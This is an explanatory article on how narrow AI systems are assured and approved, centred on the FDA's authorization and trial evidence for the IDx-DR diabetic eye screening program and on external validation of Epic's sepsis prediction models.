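# How narrow AI systems are approved in medicine, aviation and finance

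## What narrow AI systems are and what it means to approve one

A narrow AI system is an AI system that a developer builds and offers for a single stated task, with defined inputs and outputs. Examples include a program that reports whether a photograph of the retina shows diabetic eye disease and a model that estimates the chance of default from a loan application. Hospitals and banks use many such systems, and aviation authorities have begun to accept them. All three sectors had ways of judging new equipment and methods long before machine learning, and they have mostly adapted those to AI. An assurance regime is the full set of rules, evidence, reviewers and later checks by which a sector decides that people may use a system.

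Narrow AI is usually contrasted with general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines narrow AI as models and systems for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. People can use a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, for many tasks its developer did not list. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers on the law, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker brings it to market.

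A general-purpose model that a company sells for one job can be classified in two ways. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines such a model as general-purpose even after someone adapts it to a narrower set of tasks, and defines any system that runs on it as a general-purpose system. A product regulator starts with the intended use, which is the developer's formal statement of what the system is for, for whom, and under what conditions. A tool that uses a language model only to summarize X-ray reports is therefore narrow by its intended use and general-purpose by its underlying model. Both descriptions are correct, but they raise different concerns for a reviewer.

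### Narrow task, closed environment, frozen model

A chess program has one task, works in a closed environment where fixed rules limit what can happen, and usually keeps the same model from one game to the next. Each of these properties can occur without the others, but people tend to treat them as one because they so often occur together.

Self-driving cars perform a narrow task in an open environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement from an international meeting on AI safety, deals mainly with general-purpose AI and leaves self-driving cars out of its scope because they are narrow. Yet the streets they drive on can present a fallen tree, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a one-way road. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a setting an open-ended domain, one with so many possible scenarios that developers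 typically cannot anticipate and test them all.

A frozen model is a trained model that changes only when its developer releases a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such a model "locked" in its glossary of AI terms, and adds that the same input always produces the same output. A model that is not frozen keeps learning from new data, so the same input may give a different output after an update. For example, a spam filter that learns from every message its user marks as junk has a narrow task but is not frozen. A large language model can have fixed parameters, but it is not narrow, since it can write a poem or a contract. It may not meet the FDA's stricter definition either, because the software usually picks among likely words with some randomness.

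When a task is narrow, it is at least possible for testers to agree on what counts as a right answer. A closed environment limits the situations they need to test. If the model is frozen, the version a hospital uses next year will be the one that was tested. If a system lacks one of these properties, testers need some other reason to be confident in it.

Developers cannot control every condition in an open environment, but they can limit the conditions and inputs for which they claim a system works. This range is called the operational design domain. It might specify daylight, a dry runway and a certain type of camera. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists it among the concepts it developed for AI that learns from data. Defining the domain does not keep the system inside it when, for example, fog rolls in. Either the software has to detect that it has left the domain, or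 a trained person has to notice and stop relying on the system.

### From a stated scope to monitoring

The approval regimes in medicine, aviation and banking differ greatly in law but follow much the same steps. The developer states the system's scope, someone assigns a risk class, the developer produces evidence, independent people review it, someone gives permission, and monitoring follows.

A stated scope needs more detail than the name of a task. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers describe the inputs and outputs, the compatible input devices, the users and their training, the setting, and how the output fits into clinical work. It also recommends comparing the degree of automation with current care. In a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what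 people should not use the system for, a question developers may be less keen to answer.

The risk class depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how far people rely on that output. Aviation grades the rigor of development from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The same software can fall into different classes depending on how it is used. Under EASA's approach, a tool used by an aviation organization may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it should be qualified if its unverified output is used in a safety-related activity. Medicine has a similar range, from software that points a radiologist to a possible abnormality to software that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports on its own.

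Adding a human checker can lower the risk class only if the human really checks. People tend to accept automated outputs without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The authority has to ask whether the expected human role is realistic, even in difficult conditions.

The evidence has two parts, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, for example that it returns an answer within ten seconds and rejects images below a certain resolution. Validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the engineers based the requirements on sharp photographs from an eye hospital, but the nurses who use the product in small clinics often get blurred ones. The software could then meet every requirement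 and still reject half the patients' photographs.

Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" differently, for the stage at which they tune a model and choose between versions. The FDA asks developers to avoid that usage in their submissions, because tuning is part of building the model and cannot count as evidence that the finished product works. Banks use the word more broadly, for the whole independent review of a model. "The model has passed validation" can therefore mean three different things, depending on who says it.

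Testers must measure a model's performance on data that was not used to train it. Otherwise a model that had only memorized its training cases would get an excellent score. Testers also need a reference standard, an independent answer to compare with each output. For a medical image, this might be a biopsy result or the agreed reading of several specialists. The FDA defines the reference standard as the best available method of establishing the true state. That method can still be wrong, since specialists can agree on an incorrect reading. In lending, the natural reference standard is whether the borrower repaid. The bank has to wait months or years to find out, and it never finds out for applicants it turned away.

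Aviation has a further difficulty because its older method of assurance relies less on sampling outputs and more on disciplined development. Engineers write requirements, break them into smaller ones, and trace those to the code. A neural network learns its behavior from data, so engineers can't trace a requirement like "recognize a runway" to specific lines of code. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, describes the requirement-driven framework as unsuitable for certifying such systems. EASA's replacement, learning assurance, tries to apply the same discipline to learned behavior by requiring evidence that the training data, the training and the resulting model meet their requirements.

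A model needs monitoring even when it is frozen, and a frozen model is especially prone to drift, a fall in performance because the inputs or the world have changed since training. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, or a recession may change which borrowers default, while the model still applies patterns from its older training data. The FDA notes that users may not notice such changes. Detecting them requires new reference answers to compare with the model's outputs, and collecting these costs money long after the developer has sold the model.

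### What the performance figures mean

Four measures appear repeatedly in this evidence. To illustrate them, suppose an AI system screens 1,000 people for a disease, and 100 of them have it according to the reference standard.

| AI result | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Overall accuracy is 94.5%, but it is a poor guide because a program that cleared everybody would be 90% accurate and miss every person with the disease.

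A person who has just received a positive result wants to know the chance that it is correct, which is called the positive predictive value. Of the 135 people with a positive result, 90 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 67%.

Now take the same system to a population where only 20 people in 1,000 have the disease. With the same sensitivity it finds 18 of them. With the same specificity it wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. There are now 67 positive results, of which 18 are correct, and the positive predictive value has fallen to 27%. Nothing about the software has changed. There are simply more healthy people for it to be wrong about. In general, where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease:

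positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At one case per 1,000 people, the formula gives a predictive value of less than 2%. A developer who tests a system in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, can therefore report a much higher predictive value than the system would have in general practice. Even the calculated figure may be too high, because the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change if patients in the new setting have milder disease that is harder to detect.

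Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody picks the threshold above which the result counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms. AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank people across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the model ranks 85,500 of them correctly.

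AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it is easy to read too much into it. It doesn't show which threshold a hospital has chosen or how many false alarms a nurse will face on a shift. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people given a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease, or to default on a loan. A model can rank everyone perfectly and still predict risks that are all double their true level.

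All these figures require a task with a right answer and a group of people to test the system on. One can draw up such a table for a language model doing one fixed job, but no single table can cover everything else the model might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" for general-purpose AI, in which test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images.

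### Who gives permission

"Approved" can refer to three different acts. The first is approval by a public authority, where officials examine the evidence and the developer may not go ahead without their consent. In US medicine, that authority is the FDA, which has several routes to market with different evidence requirements. In aviation, authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and EASA in the European Union approve aircraft and the equipment on board.

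In third-party certification, an organization that is neither the developer nor the state decides whether to approve a product. Notified bodies certify most medical software in the EU. These are private organizations that EU states designate to assess products and audit their makers. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so the reliability of certification depends a good deal on how closely the state supervises the bodies it designates.

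A bank decides for itself whether to use a credit model, and government supervisors examine how well it manages the risk. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies, a model generally is validated before its first use, but it can be used first if the business need is urgent. The people who can stop a model often work for the bank that wants to use it, so supervisors emphasize effective challenge, which is critical review by experts with the competence, independence and standing to force changes.

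## Diabetic eye screening: a trial for an AI that diagnoses on its own

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. People often have no symptoms at first, and treatment works best early, so doctors recommend regular eye exams for everyone with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients in the United States get these exams on schedule. The trial tested IDx-DR, a program that looks for the disease in photographs of the retina taken at a primary care clinic. In April 2018 the FDA authorized it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx), now sells it as LumineticsCore.

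### What the FDA authorized

According to the FDA's summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), health care providers may use the program "to automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy". The summary limits the program to one camera, the Topcon NW400.

This wording excludes children, and the trial enrolled nobody under 22. It also excludes anyone already diagnosed with retinopathy, who needs a specialist's care rather than a screening test. The program is labeled for patients without visual symptoms, and the trial turned away people with blurred vision, floaters or earlier laser treatment of the retina. According to the warnings, clinics should not use the program to diagnose diabetes or to look for glaucoma or any other eye disease.

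Eye researchers grade retinopathy on a severity scale from the ETDRS, a large study of early treatment. A patient counts as having "more than mild" retinopathy if the worse eye is at level 35 or above, or if either eye has macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. The cutoff follows clinical practice, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or a mild form, and evaluation for possible treatment beyond that.

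The clinic employee who takes the photographs needs a four-hour course but no experience with eye cameras. The employee takes two pictures of each eye, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The software sends them to a server, where one algorithm checks the image quality and another looks for disease. The diagnostic algorithm has separate detectors for typical signs such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Most of these detectors are neural networks, and another algorithm combines their findings into one answer.

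A positive result comes with the instruction to "refer to an eye care professional", and a negative one with the instruction to "rescreen in 12 months", according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. If the images are too poor, the program gives no diagnosis, and the clinic should retest the patient or refer them to an eye doctor. The FDA warns that a patient whose eyes still can't be photographed after dilating drops may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy.

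The program is therefore autonomous only in reading the images. Clinic staff still have to take usable photographs, explain the result and arrange the referral.

### The three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by the controls each type needs, according to its *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021). Class I devices need only general controls, the basic rules that apply to all devices. Class II devices also need special controls, which the agency writes for one type of device. Class III is for devices that these controls cannot make reasonably safe and effective, or whose risks are not yet well enough understood. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the company must establish safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own device.

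Most class II devices that need FDA review go through a lighter route, the 510(k). The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally marketed in the United States. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* explains that the two need not be identical, but that the comparison covers intended use, design, performance, safety and other characteristics. A company may choose a predicate that is no longer on sale.

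IDx had no suitable predicate, because no company had an authorized program that diagnosed retinopathy by itself. A new device without a predicate automatically falls into class III, even if its risks are modest. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the De Novo route allows the agency to place such a device in class I or II if the controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. A company can apply after the FDA has rejected its claim of equivalence, or directly, as IDx did on January 12, 2018. The FDA granted the request 89 days later. If it had declined, the device would have stayed in class III, and IDx would have had to seek premarket approval or return with better data.

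The FDA based its case for class II on the consequences of an error. According to its decision summary, a missed case delays treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly and the next screening offers another chance to find it. A false alarm sends a patient to an eye exam they should be having every year anyway. This argument is reasonable for patients who return for screening but weaker for those who don't, and poor attendance was the main reason for putting a camera in primary care.

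By granting the request, the FDA created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that bind every later product of that type. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists them. A developer must provide:

- software documentation based on a hazard analysis, covering the algorithms, image requirements, cybersecurity and component failures
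- clinical data, collected under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals for sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values of positive and negative results
- evidence of how much the output varies with the user and the camera
- a training program for taking good images, and a test of its effect on users
- a protocol stating how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
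- labeling that summarizes the clinical testing and warns against use for other diseases

The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, but researchers have treated the IDx-DR trial's targets as an official standard. For example, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study of several systems in India, describes 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity as the FDA's benchmark.

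Competitors could now use the 510(k) route. The FDA cleared EyeArt, from the company Eyenuk, in August 2020 and AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, in November 2022. The special controls still required them to provide clinical data. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics also ran a new study when it paired an improved version of its own program with a handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes that study, which took place at eight primary care sites. The handheld camera takes only one image per eye and covers less of the retina, so the old results did not automatically apply.

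### How the trial worked

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues, some of whom had ties to the company, designed it with advice from the FDA on endpoints and statistics. To keep IDx away from the results, a contractor locked the software before the trial began, held the images and outputs in escrow, and did all the maintenance. IDx had no access to the system until the data were final. A separate research organization managed the data and audited the sites.

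The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades retinal images for clinical trials. After the clinic employee took the pictures for the AI, a certified photographer dilated the patient's pupils and took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the AI's answers.

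The comparison was hard for the software because the readers could see more than twice as much of the retina. In an earlier laboratory study, where experts graded the same photographs that the software analyzed, an almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97%, meaning it missed 3 in 100 cases. In the clinics, sensitivity was 87%, or 13 missed cases in 100. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the better reference images, the less experienced photographers and the less selected group of patients.

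Partway through, the trial began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar, to make sure that enough participants had the disease. Of the 819 people with complete results, 319 came from this enrichment. The counts were:

| AI result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

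The observed sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198) and the observed specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). The headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for enrichment. The positive predictive value was 73%, but enrichment raised this figure. Of the 500 people recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had the disease, compared with 24% of the whole group. At a prevalence of 19%, the observed sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 67%.

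The program flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. But it missed 3 of the 19 cases in which the OCT scans revealed swelling at the center of the macula. In a separate test of consistency, three operators using two cameras photographed each of 24 participants ten times. Only one of the 235 usable sets of images produced a different result from the others for the same person.

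### Endpoints, sample size and the confidence interval

The designers of a diagnostic trial have to decide beforehand what result would count as success and how many patients they need. To do this, they choose a null hypothesis, which is a level of performance the trial has to rule out, and an alternative, which is the performance they hope the system has. In this trial, the null and alternative values were 75% and 85% for sensitivity, and 77.5% and 82.5% for specificity.

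They then limit two kinds of bad luck. The trial should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose true sensitivity is only 75%. It should also have a good chance of passing a system whose true sensitivity is 85%. This second probability, the trial's power, had to be at least 85%. With p₀ for the null value and p₁ for the alternative, a standard formula gives the number of diseased participants:

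n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% limit and the 1.04 to a power of 85%. With 0.75 and 0.85, the formula gives 149, the number in the trial's plan. The specificity values are only 5 points apart instead of 10, so testing specificity takes many more people. The formula gives about 590 participants without the disease at 85% power and 682, the number in the plan, at 90%.

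The trial ended up with 198 diseased participants, and the uncertainty in the sensitivity follows from that number:

observed sensitivity = 173 ÷ 198 = 0.8737

standard error = √(0.8737 × 0.1263 ÷ 198) = 0.0236

95% confidence interval = 0.8737 ± 1.96 × 0.0236, or 82.7% to 92.0%

The paper's interval is slightly lower, 81.8% to 91.2%, because it comes from the statistical model. Both intervals lie entirely above 75%, so the trial rejected its null hypothesis.

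The 85% target lies inside the interval, so the trial gives strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. If the true value were exactly 85%, a trial of this size would find at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in five. According to the paper's abstract, the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints", including 85% for sensitivity. The observed sensitivity did exceed 85%, but the hypothesis test compared it with 75%. Finding only 161 of the 198 cases, or 81%, would also have been enough to rule out 75%. The result for specificity is stronger, since its interval of 88.3% to 92.7% lies above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

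### The missing results

Of the 892 participants who completed all the procedures, 40 had no complete grade from the reading center, and the AI rejected the images of another 33. (The FDA's summary gives these numbers as 35 and 38 in some places, which also total 73.) The trial's 96.1% rate of usable images is the 819 people with an AI result divided by the 852 with a complete reading center grade. About a third of participants needed at least one repeat attempt at imaging, and 24% needed dilating drops.

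Abràmoff and colleagues tested how much the 40 missing grades could matter by assuming that all of them would have contradicted the AI. In this worst case, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%. That still passes the test against 75% but misses the 85% target.

That analysis leaves out the 33 people whose images the software rejected, ten of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity is 173 of 208, or 83%. If they count as found, because clinics following the label refer them to an eye doctor, it is 183 of 208, or 88%. Which figure applies to a clinic depends on whether it makes those referrals.

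Nearly half of the people without a full result had a clouded lens or one that the readers could not grade, compared with a tenth of the others. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but its counts show that 34 of the 73 people without a full result were Black, compared with 231 of the other 819. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The paper also found no effect of race on accuracy, but only among the people who got a result.

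### Accuracy and unusable images in later studies

Two studies from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, tested the program under more difficult conditions. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,716 patients with undilated pupils. The software rejected the images of 25.5% of them for poor quality, and another 7.8% lacked a complete set. Among the 1,145 patients who got a result, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 83%. With all 1,716 patients included, sensitivity was 53%.

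These figures are compatible. According to the ophthalmologists, 313 of the patients had more than mild retinopathy. The program flagged 165 of them, wrongly cleared 18 and gave no result for the other 130. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, it misses only the 18. It would then refer 900 of the 1,716 patients, so the AI would have saved a little less than half of the specialist exams.

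Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, looked more closely at why images fail. Their 875 patients came from the same hospital in an overlapping period, so the study is not independent confirmation. Only 63% of patients got a result. Small pupils were a major obstacle, and only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 millimeters got one. Practice also mattered. One medical student's share of rejected images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

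Neither study followed the US instructions. Staff gave no dilating drops, a few patients were photographed with a different camera, and Hunfeld and colleagues did not allow retakes after a rejection. About a quarter of participants in the US trial had needed the drops, so a high failure rate without them is not surprising. The German researchers left out the drops because they carry a small risk for some patients and no eye doctor would be present at a real screening. A clinic that makes the same choice can't expect the 96% from the trial. But *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a primary care program in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and only 1.6% of patients needed dilation.

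The accuracy figures also depend on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), a review, describes a study of IDx-DR on Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes. Three specialists graded the images by two sets of criteria, and the program's sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68% under the other. The program's outputs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how each set defined a patient who needs referral.

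### From a positive result to better eyesight

Adoption was slow after authorization. US clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system. The same review notes that the company accepts liability for the diagnosis by contract, which is unusual in medicine.

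A diagnosis helps only if the patient then sees an eye doctor. The best evidence on whether patients do so comes from a randomized trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Its participants were young people with diabetes, younger than the patients covered by the FDA's intended use. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026), everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those who got a conventional referral. The design nearly guaranteed that difference, because the AI exam took place during the diabetes visit. The follow-up rate is more informative. Of the participants with an abnormal AI result, 64% went on to an eye-care provider. That is a clear improvement on the 22% in the control group, but more than a third of the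 people who most needed to go still did not.

Studies of adults also suggest that AI screening increases follow-up. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) reports that in a US program using IDx-DR supported by human graders, 99 of 279 patients had a follow-up visit within three months, compared with 14 of 117 without the AI. The comparison was not randomized. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) pooled six studies of various systems and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), though results varied widely between studies. The effect was largest where clinics had also changed whom they referred, and most of the programs used the immediate result to encourage patients to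 go. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the reorganized care rather than the algorithm.

The program may also reach people whom ordinary referral misses. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,745 patients with diabetes who came to the Wilmer Eye Institute at Johns Hopkins. African Americans made up 64.9% of the 393 patients who came through AI screening and 44.4% of those referred by a primary care doctor, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for social and clinical differences, but they call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. Coauthor Michael Abràmoff is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics. Because everyone in the study had already reached the eye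 clinic, the percentages don't show what share of referred patients attended.

The 2018 trial could not answer any of these questions because it compared two readings of the same eyes on a single visit. It also gives little reason to rely on the program to detect other eye diseases. The program flagged only five of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It was not designed to find glaucoma, but a patient who takes a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy may skip the exam that would have found it.

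The trial also didn't measure whether screening preserved patients' sight. That would require following patients for years and comparing them with a similar group without AI screening. The FDA instead relied on existing knowledge that early detection allows doctors to provide treatment that can prevent vision loss. This inference is well founded for patients who get treated, but it can't show how many people in a given clinic will get treatment. T.Y. Alvin Liu, who led the Johns Hopkins study, said in 2026 that researchers still need to find out whether better access to testing improves patients' long-term vision.

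## Sepsis prediction: one model outside review and one inside it

In sepsis, an extreme immune reaction to an infection can damage the patient's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalizations for sepsis a year in the United States. It also cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The FDA could argue that the next screening would probably catch a missed case of retinopathy, but a patient with sepsis may not live that long.

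Two AI systems estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it without FDA authorization. In April 2024 the Chicago company Prenosis received a De Novo authorization from the FDA for its Sepsis ImmunoScore. According to MedTech Dive, this was the first AI tool for sepsis the agency had authorized, although hospitals were already using others it had not reviewed.

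### Epic's first model at a new hospital

The first Epic model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a risk. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

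In an external validation, researchers test a model on patients from places that had no part in building it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in 2021, using more than 38,000 hospitalizations. They found an AUC of only 0.63, as Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) note in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, their paper on the ImmunoScore. Patient Safety Solutions gives the other results: the model raised alerts on 18% of patients, with a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, those rates work out to roughly:

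| Model result | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (180 ÷ 22), and the model would still miss two-thirds of cases. A high rate of false alarms also leads to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many unhelpful warnings that they start to dismiss useful ones.

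Michigan's result was not an outlier. The meta-analysis combined three studies with 922,754 patient encounters and found a pooled AUC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A good warning would be especially useful at these hospitals.

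### How timing and treatment can inflate a score

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. According to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis. He considered that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals assign billing codes to a whole stay, so the codes don't show the hour when sepsis began.

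Many researchers instead use Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. This gives each case a time of onset, but measuring alerts against that time can still make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10 a.m. and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so the order raises its score and triggers an alert at 11. At 2 p.m. blood tests show that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the definition. The alert is counted as three hours early, even though it came an hour after the doctor suspected the infection.

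The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name this as one possible reason the model performed poorly and Epic's results differed from everyone else's.

Treatment can also distort the reference standard. To identify a suspected infection in old records, researchers typically look for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert is more likely to look correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated doesn't count as a case. A correct alert can also look wrong. If it leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will count as a false alarm.

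Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction, a problem examined in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). If the model produces a score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays a week gets about 670 scores. A per-patient analysis may use only the highest one, even if it came days before the sepsis. In a per-prediction analysis, researchers check whether sepsis followed each high score within a set time, such as 12 hours. This is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears.

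### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals can tune it with data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic had told the researchers in February 2025 that its own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time independent testing supported the developer's figures, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model detected 60% of the cases in the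 analysis.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC, per patient encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| High scores per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The third row is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. The fourth is much higher because it counts every score above the threshold, including repeated ones for the same patient. A hospital can silence further alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

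The new version was clearly better than the old one, which the hospitals kept running silently. At the same 60% sensitivity, the old model flagged 7 to 14 patients per true case. The new model's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the comparison time to the doctor's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis). Among the cases it caught, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

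The last row of the table makes the sensitivity less impressive. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Doctors may well have recognized sepsis in many of these patients without help, but the model could not have warned them.

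All four health systems in the study had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

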